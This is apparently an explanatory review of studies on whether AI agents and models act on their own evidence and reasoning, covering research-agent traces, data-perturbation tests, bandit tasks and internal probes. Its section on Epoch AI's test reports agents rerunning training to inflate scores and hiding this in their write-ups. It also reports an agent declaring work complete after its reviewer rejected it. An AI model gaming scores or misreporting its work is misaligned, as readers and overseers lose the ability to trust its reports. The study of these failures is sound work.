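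The two prompts also helped with different rules. On rules about signs, such as "all positive", the six models with a chain of thought solved 14% of games with no added prompt, 26% with Think-in-Opposites and 72% with Dual-Goal. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", Dual-Goal lowered their success from 65% to 57%. If the prompts had worked only as reminders to seek counterexamples, they should have helped with much the same rules. Dual-Goal may have helped with signs because having to describe the triples that break the rule makes a model more likely to think of negative numbers.

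Dual-Goal can even raise the I:C ratio without making a model try to disprove anything. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which people did much better at Wason's game when the experimenter called the two kinds of triple DAX and MED. These people tested even fewer triples that conflicted with their guess than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate rules and tried to confirm each one. Jhaveri and colleagues count a triple that a model expects to be MED as incompatible with its DAX guess, so an attempt to confirm the MED rule looks like an attempt to disprove the DAX rule.

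Jhaveri and colleagues didn't try a prompt that only said "try to prove your guess wrong", and they didn't ask the models whether they knew the norm. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report asking either. Most of these models could probably explain confirmation bias, but that wouldn't show they could pick a good test.

One way to check whether a model can test guesses well is to give it a guess that someone else made. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses, as in Wason's game. If a model chose good tests for another player's guess but not for its own, it would clearly have the skill. If it chose poor tests for both, a reminder alone would probably not help.

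## Do research agents act on the evidence they collect?

Research agents built on models from 2024 to 2026 often collected evidence and then left it out of their reasoning, or kept an answer that the evidence no longer supported. This matters more when no one can check the result. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, but in chemistry or biology a reader often has to trust the agent's account of what it found.

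A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as running a program or requesting a measurement. A program called the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. According to *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of such agents, they should be able to propose hypotheses, design experiments, test the hypotheses against evidence and update their beliefs.

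In Wason's number game, every reply from the experimenter bears on the player's guess, but a research agent has to work out which of the file lists, error messages and spectra it receives are relevant.

### Results that agents never used

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent has to discover something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a solution (by adding reagents and watching for coloured solids) or the structure of an unknown molecule (from its spectra). The agents handled the procedures well, but on the broadest versions of the ion and molecule tasks, even the best combination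 of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers turned each trace (the full record of a run) in a sample into a graph. The points in a graph are hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgements and commitments to an answer. The arrows show how these are related, such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no arrow to a test, which is an untested claim.

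| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| At least one result that the agent never used | 68% |
| At least one hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 71% |
| A hypothesis revised after evidence against it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It requested a list of possible structures and received 20, including the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

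In another trace, the same model proposed that its molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed only three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer without proposing any other structure, saying that simulations can contain errors.

### How far to trust the rates

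The 68% figure is easy to misread. It is the share of traces with at least one unused result, and an agent that collects more results has more chances to leave one unused. Suppose an agent overlooks each result with a probability of only 5%. Over a run with 20 results, the chance that it overlooks at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This may explain an odd difference between the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a result unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, yet it also revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence more often (41% of traces, compared with 13%). Claude also tended to call more tools.

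Many of the unused results may have been trivial. The coding scheme counts every reply from a tool as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. This would help explain why unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82% of traces) and less common in the discovery domains (60%). Agents also seldom need to change their minds in routine work, because an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise. More worryingly, 63% of traces in the discovery domains contained an untested claim.

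Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the traces, including its own. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. However, they were judging existing labels, while the finding that an agent ignored evidence depends on arrows the coder left out. The coder was instructed to omit an arrow when uncertain, which makes evidence look unused. It also read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss that an agent used a result much later.

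The coder could also see only what the agent wrote. A model may read that a solution is acidic and choose the next reagent accordingly without mentioning the acidity. The paper also gives conflicting figures for Claude's revisions. The 41% comes from an appendix table, but a passage in the same appendix gives 4%.

These problems make the exact rates unreliable, and 68% is not the share of evidence that agents ignore. But they don't account for the ester trace, in which the agent stated the contradiction and then disregarded it. Ríos-García and colleagues report no comparison with human chemists, so it is also unclear how much better a person's notes would look under the same coding.

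### Does the scaffold make a difference?

Developers often try to fix an agent's weaknesses by improving its scaffold. To find out how much the scaffold contributes, Ríos-García and colleagues tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to the agents' success rates. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

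But the two scaffolds hardly differed. In one, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests in a single stream of text, while in the other it sends the requests in a structured format. The researchers left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those that plan ahead or have several models criticise each other. Their graphs also cover only the first scaffold, so the rates in the table can't show whether the second changed how agents treated evidence. The 1.5% therefore shows that the format of tool requests matters little, but a different kind of scaffold could still help.

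In another experiment, the researchers gave an agent the beginning of an earlier successful run as though it were the agent's own work. The scaffold reran each tool call, so the results were real, and the agent continued from there. One or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate in the machine-learning tasks but made little difference in the ion and molecule tasks. Success there rose sharply only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

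In the opposite experiment, the nearly complete run came from a failed attempt, and success in the ion and molecule tasks fell to 12% or less. Agents rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning that appeared to be their own. This resembles the self-correction blind spot that Tsui found in single answers.

According to the abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persisted even when agents received nearly complete successful runs, but the reported results of this experiment are success rates, which did rise. The experiment does show that a couple of good steps don't lead an agent to continue well in a task that requires discovery. It doesn't measure the gap between prompted and unprompted reasoning, because no version included an instruction to test every hypothesis or account for every result.

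### Removing or reversing the evidence

A more direct way to test whether an agent uses its evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about data from individual cells, 11 on gene activity and 7 on the proportions of cell types. They made three altered versions of each dataset. The first only shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the identifiers, so the answer should stay the same. The second removed the evidence for the right answer. The third changed the data to support a different option.

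One question uses data from human hamstring tendon and asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The right answer is PECAM1. For the second version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". For the third version, they swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so that PAX7 appeared to be the marker. Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to PAX7 in all three.

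The table shows the results for all 18 questions. An agent's answer counts as grounded if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
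| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Shuffling the data changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent, so the other changes did affect the answers. But the models could answer most questions without any data, evidently from what they had learned in training. When the evidence was missing, the three Claude models reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway.

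Lack of skill at reading data explains little of this. For the ten questions that named genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with the data hardly changed. They followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. When the agents recognised the genes, they often relied on what they already knew instead of the data.

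Some of this reliance is reasonable. When the evidence was missing, the agents still had to pick one of the options, and ruling out the other three is a fair way to do that. Zhang and Li also tried adding an option for insufficient data. The Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never when the data were intact. So the answer format caused much of the apparent failure, although adding the option also gave the models a hint that something might be missing.

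Reversed evidence is harder to judge, because a biologist who found PECAM1, a well-known marker of endothelial cells, in the wrong cells might sensibly suspect a mislabelled file. In a question about a gene known to be active in the rods of the eye, Sonnet 5 found the gene most active in cones, said that the data column "looks mis-annotated", and answered from known biology. That is defensible because the reader learns about the conflict, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than the rest (67%).

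The agents disclosed more when asked directly. In every run, they had to rate how well the data supported the answer, and agents that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support only 13% of the time. They seem to have known that their evidence was weak, but they seldom explained why unless the form required it.

### Requiring an agent to record its beliefs

If agents rarely revise their beliefs unprompted, a scaffold could require them to keep a record. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces one called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true. To change the probability, the agent has to attach a piece of evidence and state whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis. For calculations and analyses, it also has to certify that the result is trustworthy. The register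 accepts the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. When the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason.

In each task, the agent used a computer model of the forces between atoms to find out which crystal structure the model predicts for each compound in a family, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 proposed an explanation from standard chemistry and gave it a probability of 0.50. After testing it, the agent lowered the probability to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, and lowered that to 0.18 after further tests.

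Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that used the same model and computational tools but had a scaffold built around planning. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The agent using the protocol updated a belief in the step after collecting evidence 78% of the time.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the protocol gives one agent a special tool for updating beliefs, while the other has to report its updates unprompted in its text. Each agent had only three runs. The agent with the protocol also judges its own evidence and chooses its own probabilities. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 fell below 0.5. As Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, the agent may have been right about all of these hypotheses, or it may not have tested them hard enough.

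They don't report whether the protocol led to better answers than planning did. Their results show that GPT-5.5 can keep an orderly account of its beliefs when its tools require one. Weaker models struggled even then. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and never attached a result to any.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a scientist needs to ask by default, "what would the evidence look like if my hypothesis were wrong?" Trained scientists ask this about any result, even a welcome one. In the paper's example, a researcher looking for a better battery material has a simulation that predicts high conductivity, and checks whether the prediction comes from an assumption in the simulation before making the material. Bisht and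 colleagues regard answering such a question when prompted as a different operation from asking it unprompted. They add that people don't ask it spontaneously either, and learn to do so through years of practice.

This is the distinction between skill and disposition, but the paper doesn't measure it. As evidence that agents lack the habit, it cites the study of 25,000 runs, with which it shares two authors. That study never instructed agents to ask what would prove them wrong, so it can't show how much the instruction would help.

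### Write-ups that leave out weak evidence

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method for language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method was slow, and after an adjustment for this, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

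Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. For example, if a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs typically beats the average by about 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

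Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, the models had the relevant fact but left it out of the report, and they knew the norm well enough to state that they were breaking it.

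Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried the same method but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results.

An agent may also disregard criticism that it asked for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions that human researchers had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Research & Development World, a trade publication, reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. When Kirgis's team repeated one experiment with a different scaffold, nearly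 every failure recurred.

### When something else catches the mistakes

Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. They note that in mathematics, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof) either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a standard calculation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a compound is stable. Making the compound can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

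AI's 2026 mathematical results fit this contrast. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the proof assistant Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have gone through and understood it. Readers can trust these proofs without knowing whether the agents ignored evidence or held on to bad guesses along the way, because a faulty step would have failed the check.

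A reliable check also makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose an agent solves a problem in one attempt out of five. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

and the checker will identify the successful one. Without a checker, a user with 20 different answers doesn't know which to believe.

Even a fairly good check may not be enough when correct answers are rare. Suppose only 1% of an agent's answers are right, and the check accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

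0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

This is the same calculation as in the taxi problem, with the check in place of the witness. The check in Epoch AI's test was a score, and random variation lets some useless methods pass. More of them pass if an agent keeps rerunning its experiment. The answer key in Zhang and Li's questions is also an imperfect check, since it gives full marks to an agent that ignored the data. That does no harm when the answer is already known. But people give an agent new data to learn something that isn't known, and what the model remembers may then be wrong.

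Proof assistants confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluid speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof assistant can accept both this proof and OpenAI's, but a reader has to compare the two statements to see that the theorems are different.

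Much of AI's mathematics also comes without a formal proof. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), so readers have to find the mistakes in the rest themselves.

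An agent that ignores its own results wastes attempts, even when every answer is checked perfectly. In laboratory science and open-ended research, such poor habits can also mislead people. A reader of Fable 5's report would have needed the full record of training runs to see how little the method did. Owen and Bye had to check each of the agents' results, and they point out that this makes AI less useful for research.

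## Is the missing element skill, alertness or willingness?

Models lack each of the three in some situations. Many models from 2024 and 2025 could not reliably recognise a bias in a real person's message even when the question named the bias, which suggests their skill is shallow. Models also answer many faulty requests without noticing the fault, a failure of alertness. And they sometimes write down a problem and then act as though they hadn't, which in a person would look like unwillingness. But several experiments that seem to show unwillingness partly measure skill, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than working out what to do about it.

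### What each explanation predicts

In the earlier example, a user asks for a memo on why sales fell after a website redesign, and the model simply blames the redesign. It could have done so because it lacked skill, alertness or willingness.

- Shallow skill: the model can define confirmation bias but can't work out what evidence would count against its explanation. If the user adds "watch out for confirmation bias", the memo gains a paragraph about bias and still leaves out the January figures.
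- Low alertness: the model could find the counterevidence, but nothing in the request triggers the search. Its chain of thought never mentions another cause. The reminder fixes the memo.
- Low willingness: the chain of thought mentions that sales may fall every January, but the memo doesn't. A reminder to look for other causes adds little, because the model already found one. An instruction to list all doubts in the memo would help.

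The faults correspond to the three factors that Perkins and colleagues describe. Suppose three models each mention the January figures in 20% of memos. The first has shallow skill and succeeds in only 20% of its attempts, the second notices only 20% of occasions, and the third acts on only 20% of what it notices. If all three are told to look for counterevidence and report it, the first stays at 20% and the other two rise to 100%. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to read the chain of thought or test the instruction to look separately from the instruction to report.

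Skill is less definite than this suggests. Saying that a model can apply a norm means that it would do so if asked in a certain way, so a skill is also a disposition, with a different trigger. The trigger might be a general instruction, such as "Look for evidence against your explanation", or a specific question, such as "Did sales also fall in the shops?", which supplies much of the reasoning. A model may respond to the question but not to the instruction. It is therefore more useful to ask which triggers produce the behaviour, and how much of the reasoning each one supplies, than to ask whether the model has the skill.

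### Correct definitions and poor use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but the words it supplied for an ABAB poem didn't rhyme. It then answered correctly that they didn't rhyme.

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. For the biases, the tasks were:

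- Classify: decide whether the writer of a Reddit post shows a named bias. The posts came from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- Generate: write an example that shows two named biases and avoids a third.
- Edit: write one line of dialogue that would add a bias to a post or remove it.

The Potemkin rate is how often a model answers wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this figure so that random guessing would score 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that models were wrong about 27% of the time. The table's figures for each field are simple averages of the seven models' rates.

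| Concepts | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The biases differ from the other concepts. Models were fairly good at writing examples of a bias, with failure rates from 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.27 for Qwen2-VL. They were poor at recognising one in a real post, where the scaled rates ran from 0.62 to 0.82, or 31% to 41% wrong answers. Failure rates for editing fell in between, from 0 to 0.64. The high overall rate for generating comes mostly from game theory, where the model had to construct payoff tables that met exact numerical conditions, which is difficult for reasons that have little to do with understanding the concept.

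Recognising a bias in a post is also partly a matter of opinion. The answer key is the majority view of three experts, and reasonable people can disagree about whether someone who distrusts a secretive girlfriend is being unduly cynical. Mancoridis and colleagues give no human score for comparison. In another test, they had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, and each model then classified its own in a separate conversation. For the biases, models contradicted themselves only about 6% of the time on average. So the models seem to have a fairly consistent idea of each bias but have trouble applying it to messy real cases, or at least applying it as the experts do.

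That matters for unprompted reasoning, because noticing a bias in its own memo is a harder version of the classification task for a model: the text is messy and nobody has named the bias. If the model often answers wrongly even when the question names the bias, a reminder can help only to a limited extent. The seven models are old, but Claude Sonnet 5 still mistook many sound arguments for fallacies in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

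### A correct calculation and the wrong choice

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for when a model works out what to do and then does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) using a bandit problem, in which a player has 50 presses to spread across several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one.

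A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each button a value and presses the button with the highest:

value = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses in the game so far, and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. The bonus is infinite for a button with no presses, so a player following the rule tries every button at least once.

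Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the values and choose accordingly. In 87% of its decisions, the calculated values put the right button on top. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

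One published response shows how this can happen. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated values of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for every other button, with the note "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it.

This counts as correct knowledge under the scoring because the infinite values were right. (The other two values should both have been about 1.6, but only which button has the highest value affects the score.) Yet the model's conclusion that green had the highest value contradicts its own figures. It went wrong in getting from the values to a decision, rather than deciding on the best button and then declining to press it. That is a failure of skill as much as of willingness. We can't tell from one response how many of the others went wrong in the same way.

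Low alertness can't be the cause, since the instructions already told the model to act on its calculations. The weakness also seems narrow. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start of the game, it did almost as well as the rule. Its main failure was not switching from a button that was giving good rewards to one it had never tried.

### Reasoning steps that models have but don't use

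Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, looked for skills that models have but don't use. (A different team made the Premise Critique Bench.) They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal and judging one's own knowledge. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 records of reasoning by 18 models.

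Nearly every element appeared in the models' reasoning, but not always where it was needed. The researchers gave 30 problems both to people, who thought aloud, and to 15 of the models. Some problems were well structured, with a clear answer, and others were ill-structured, with unclear goals and several defensible solutions. People checked their reasoning about equally often on both kinds, while models checked theirs much less on the ill-structured ones. A checkable answer therefore seems to be one condition that triggers checking in these models. Most occasions for seeking counterevidence or considering base rates, including the memo about the redesign, don't have a checkable answer.

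Models also tended to start solving a problem before working out what kind of problem it was. On problems that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of the models' records began by reasoning straight towards a solution. The records most associated with success began by picking out the relevant facts.

To test whether models could do better with help, Li and colleagues extracted the typical order of steps from successful records for each type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these steps into plain instructions, which the researchers placed before the question. The instructions for a dilemma were to identify the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each. Fifteen open models attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the instructions.

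| Change in accuracy (points) | All problems | Ill-structured problems | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest models | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Five middle models | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five weakest models | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The researchers conclude that capable models have reasoning abilities they don't use on their own. The pattern fits this conclusion, since a model can benefit from a plan only if it can carry out the steps. For the weakest models, the effort of following the plan may have outweighed its benefit, although their losses came from problems other than the ill-structured ones. The strongest models tested were still well below the leading models, even those of 2025, as all five are open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

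However, as well as reminding the models to think, the guidance gave them an approach. Someone else had already identified the type of problem, found which steps tend to work for it, and put them in order. Choosing an approach is a large part of solving an ill-structured problem, so some of the improvement came from information the models didn't have to supply. A fairer test of unused skill would include a short reminder such as "work out what kind of problem this is before you answer".

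The grading may also have favoured the guided answers. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Answers that followed Claude's instructions may have looked more like Claude's answer without being better.

### Telling a model where it is weak

One reasonable norm is to get help with questions one tends to get wrong. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether 16 models follow it, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open Llama models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and classed a subject as weak if the model scored below its own median. The models then worked on tasks with two parts from different subjects. They could answer each part themselves or avoid doing so, for example by handing it to a tool. Wang counted it as a confident failure when a model answered a part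 in a weak subject itself and got it wrong.

| What the model received | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 60.0% |
| The task and its own accuracy scores | 60.5% |
| The task, its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| The task, with an outside program deciding what to hand over | 14.3% |

Giving a typical model its scores didn't change what it did. Wang concludes that the models lack control over their actions more than they lack self-knowledge. This is the study's best evidence for low willingness, since the scores were in the prompt and the models did not act on them. But a model also had to recognize that a question belonged to one of its weak subjects, so low alertness could explain part of the failure. Instructing the models to use the scores reduced failures by only about nine points, much less than the warning about faulty premises did.

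The last row is less impressive than it looks. A model can't fail in weak subjects that a program takes away from it, so the result is no evidence of how the model reasons. Someone also has to answer the questions that the program hands over. When Wang assumed a helper who was right about half the time, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 37% to 48%. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary because the model would not have failed.

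Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures. But they had also answered nearly all the knowledge questions correctly, so they had few weaknesses to take into account.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong order

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model ran the stockroom of an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks. Costs depended on six hidden conditions, including the state of the port, the supplier's health and the level of demand. The model saw only symptoms of these conditions, such as how long ships were waiting for a berth. Every week it had to order stock and write down its reasons. The instructions explained the rules but gave no advice on strategy.

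Deb and Krishnan compared each model's total cost with that of two programs. One ignores the symptoms and always restocks to the same level. The other applies Bayes' rule to the symptoms that the model sees and picks the action that looks cheapest. The skill score is

skill = (cost of simple program − cost of model) / (cost of simple program − cost of Bayesian program)

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the Bayesian program. In one game the simple program spent $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a score of 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table covers 50 games per model.

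| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score | Ran short in weeks with a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named most of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began. But Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have spent less on average if they had ignored all the symptoms, so noticing problems was not what separated good results from bad ones.

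The last column is not a very good measure of the failure to act. A shortage may result from an order placed several weeks earlier. All four models also ran short more often in weeks when they had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when they had missed one. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to cope with.

The individual games are more revealing. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port. Its shelves were empty, but it declined to order more because it had 104 units on the way, although many of them were held up by the congestion it had just described. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised that a canal had closed. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered 80 units, even though it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. The closure lasted two weeks, and the model scored −1.45 for that game.

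Both models acted on their diagnoses. Claude stopped ordering because of the congestion, and DeepSeek reacted far too strongly to the closure. They lacked the skill to choose a response in proportion to the problem, which requires estimating how long a disruption will last and what each option will cost. The Bayesian program had an advantage because it knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. GPT-5.4's failures look more like inaction. In 87% of the games with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in a rate, although the reasons it gave each week mentioned the spikes.

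The high detection rates in STOCKTAKE are also weaker evidence of alertness than they seem. The instructions described the hidden conditions, and the model had to explain its thinking before every order. Without these cues, it might have noticed much less.

### Signals inside the model

A model may detect a problem without mentioning it in its text. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, while it sorted 400 patient messages. Physicians judged that 144 of the messages described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 did not.

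The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless message 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks pairs of messages, while 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged in its replies. A model with perfect knowledge could also flag 45% of hazards if it raised the alarm only in the most serious cases. The researchers detected alarms by searching the replies for words that signal urgency, so they may have missed warnings that were phrased differently.

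The messages themselves pose a further problem. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe could do well just by telling the two sources apart. If it gave every physician-written message a high score and every real one a low score, its AUROC would be

½ × (132/144 + 188/256) ≈ 83%

without any medical knowledge. The actual probe did better than that, so it probably picked up something about the hazards too, but 98.2% overstates how much.

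A probe also can't show that the model uses the information it detects. Basu and colleagues tried to make the model use it by pushing its internal activity towards the pattern found when it caught a hazard. The strongest push corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct alarms. A weaker push corrected 5 and spoiled 5, while a random push of the same size corrected 7. We might expect a larger effect if the model had fully recognised the hazards and only failed to mention them, but the method may be too crude.

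Deb and Krishnan summarise two other 2026 studies that found a similar separation. In strategic games, models often had accurate internal beliefs about an opponent, but these beliefs were only weakly linked to their moves. When models decided whether to use a tool, researchers could read from the internal activity both whether the model registered a need for the tool and whether it would use it, but these two signals diverged in the later stages of processing. This suggests that a model can register a relevant fact but lose it before acting, without anything resembling a decision to ignore it.

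### How much a prompt gives away

A model's improvement after a prompt is evidence of unused skill only to the extent that the prompt leaves the reasoning to the model. The prompts used in experiments so far vary greatly in how much reasoning they leave to it.

| Prompt | What it gives the model | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", after an error in the model's answer | No information about the error | Unused skill |
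| "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises" | The kind of flaw to look for, and a request to report it | Unused skill, with low alertness or low willingness |
| A warning against fallacies, with a definition and examples | The norm itself and what breaking it looks like | Unused skill or new knowledge |
| Think-in-Opposites | A method for finding a counterexample | Possibly just a better method |
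| Guidance on structuring the answer | A method chosen for that type of problem | Ability to follow a plan, and perhaps little more |

A prompt that fails is also informative. In MIRROR, giving models accuracy scores changed nothing, so lack of that information can't have been the main problem.

### Matching the explanations to the failures

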